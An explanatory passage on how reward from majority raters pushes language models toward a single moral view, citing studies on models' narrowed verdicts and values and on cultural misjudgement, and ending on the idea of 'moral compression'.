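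Suppose that 70% of raters hold one view and 30% hold another, and that post-training gives the model one point whenever a randomly chosen rater agrees with its answer. Always giving the majority view earns 0.7 points on average, while giving each view as often as raters hold it earns only 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58. The reward therefore pushes the model towards always giving the majority view, though developers often limit this by penalising large departures from the pretrained model. The minority view can disappear from the model's answers and still be represented inside it.

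Finished models tend to give one view. In *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) took 1,618 real conflicts from Reddit and asked each model for as many verdicts on each conflict as people had given. The models matched people well when nearly everyone agreed. When people were almost evenly split, GPT models' share of "acceptable" verdicts differed from people's by about 34 percentage points on average, because the models often gave the same verdict nearly every time. The models also drew on a narrower range of values in their reasons. Their ten most common values made up 82% of those they mentioned, compared with 35% for people, and autonomy alone made up 22%, compared with 5.5%.

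If one person were asked the same question thirty times, they would also give mostly the same answer, so this pattern doesn't count against models as judges. It matters more in a model because millions of people may take advice from the same one. When Russo and colleagues put values that people had used in similar conflicts into the prompt, the match with people improved by 64%. The models could evidently argue from values they seldom raised themselves, though the prompt told them which ones to use.

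Models may also misjudge what people in other cultures value. PsyPost's *Scientists tested AI's moral compass* (2026) describes a study by Mohammad Atari and colleagues in which models overestimated the moral concerns of people in Western countries and underestimated those of people elsewhere. Uneven training text could cause this as easily as post-training could.

Post-training also requires developers to decide which views count. *Governing AI through character* uses the term "moral compression" for turning many conflicting moral views into a short list of principles or a score that developers can train on. A model could avoid some of this compression by presenting several views. If asked about the deer, it might explain why a vet would probably end its suffering and why a Jain monk would refuse to kill it. That would preserve the disagreement, but the driver would still have to decide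 what to do.
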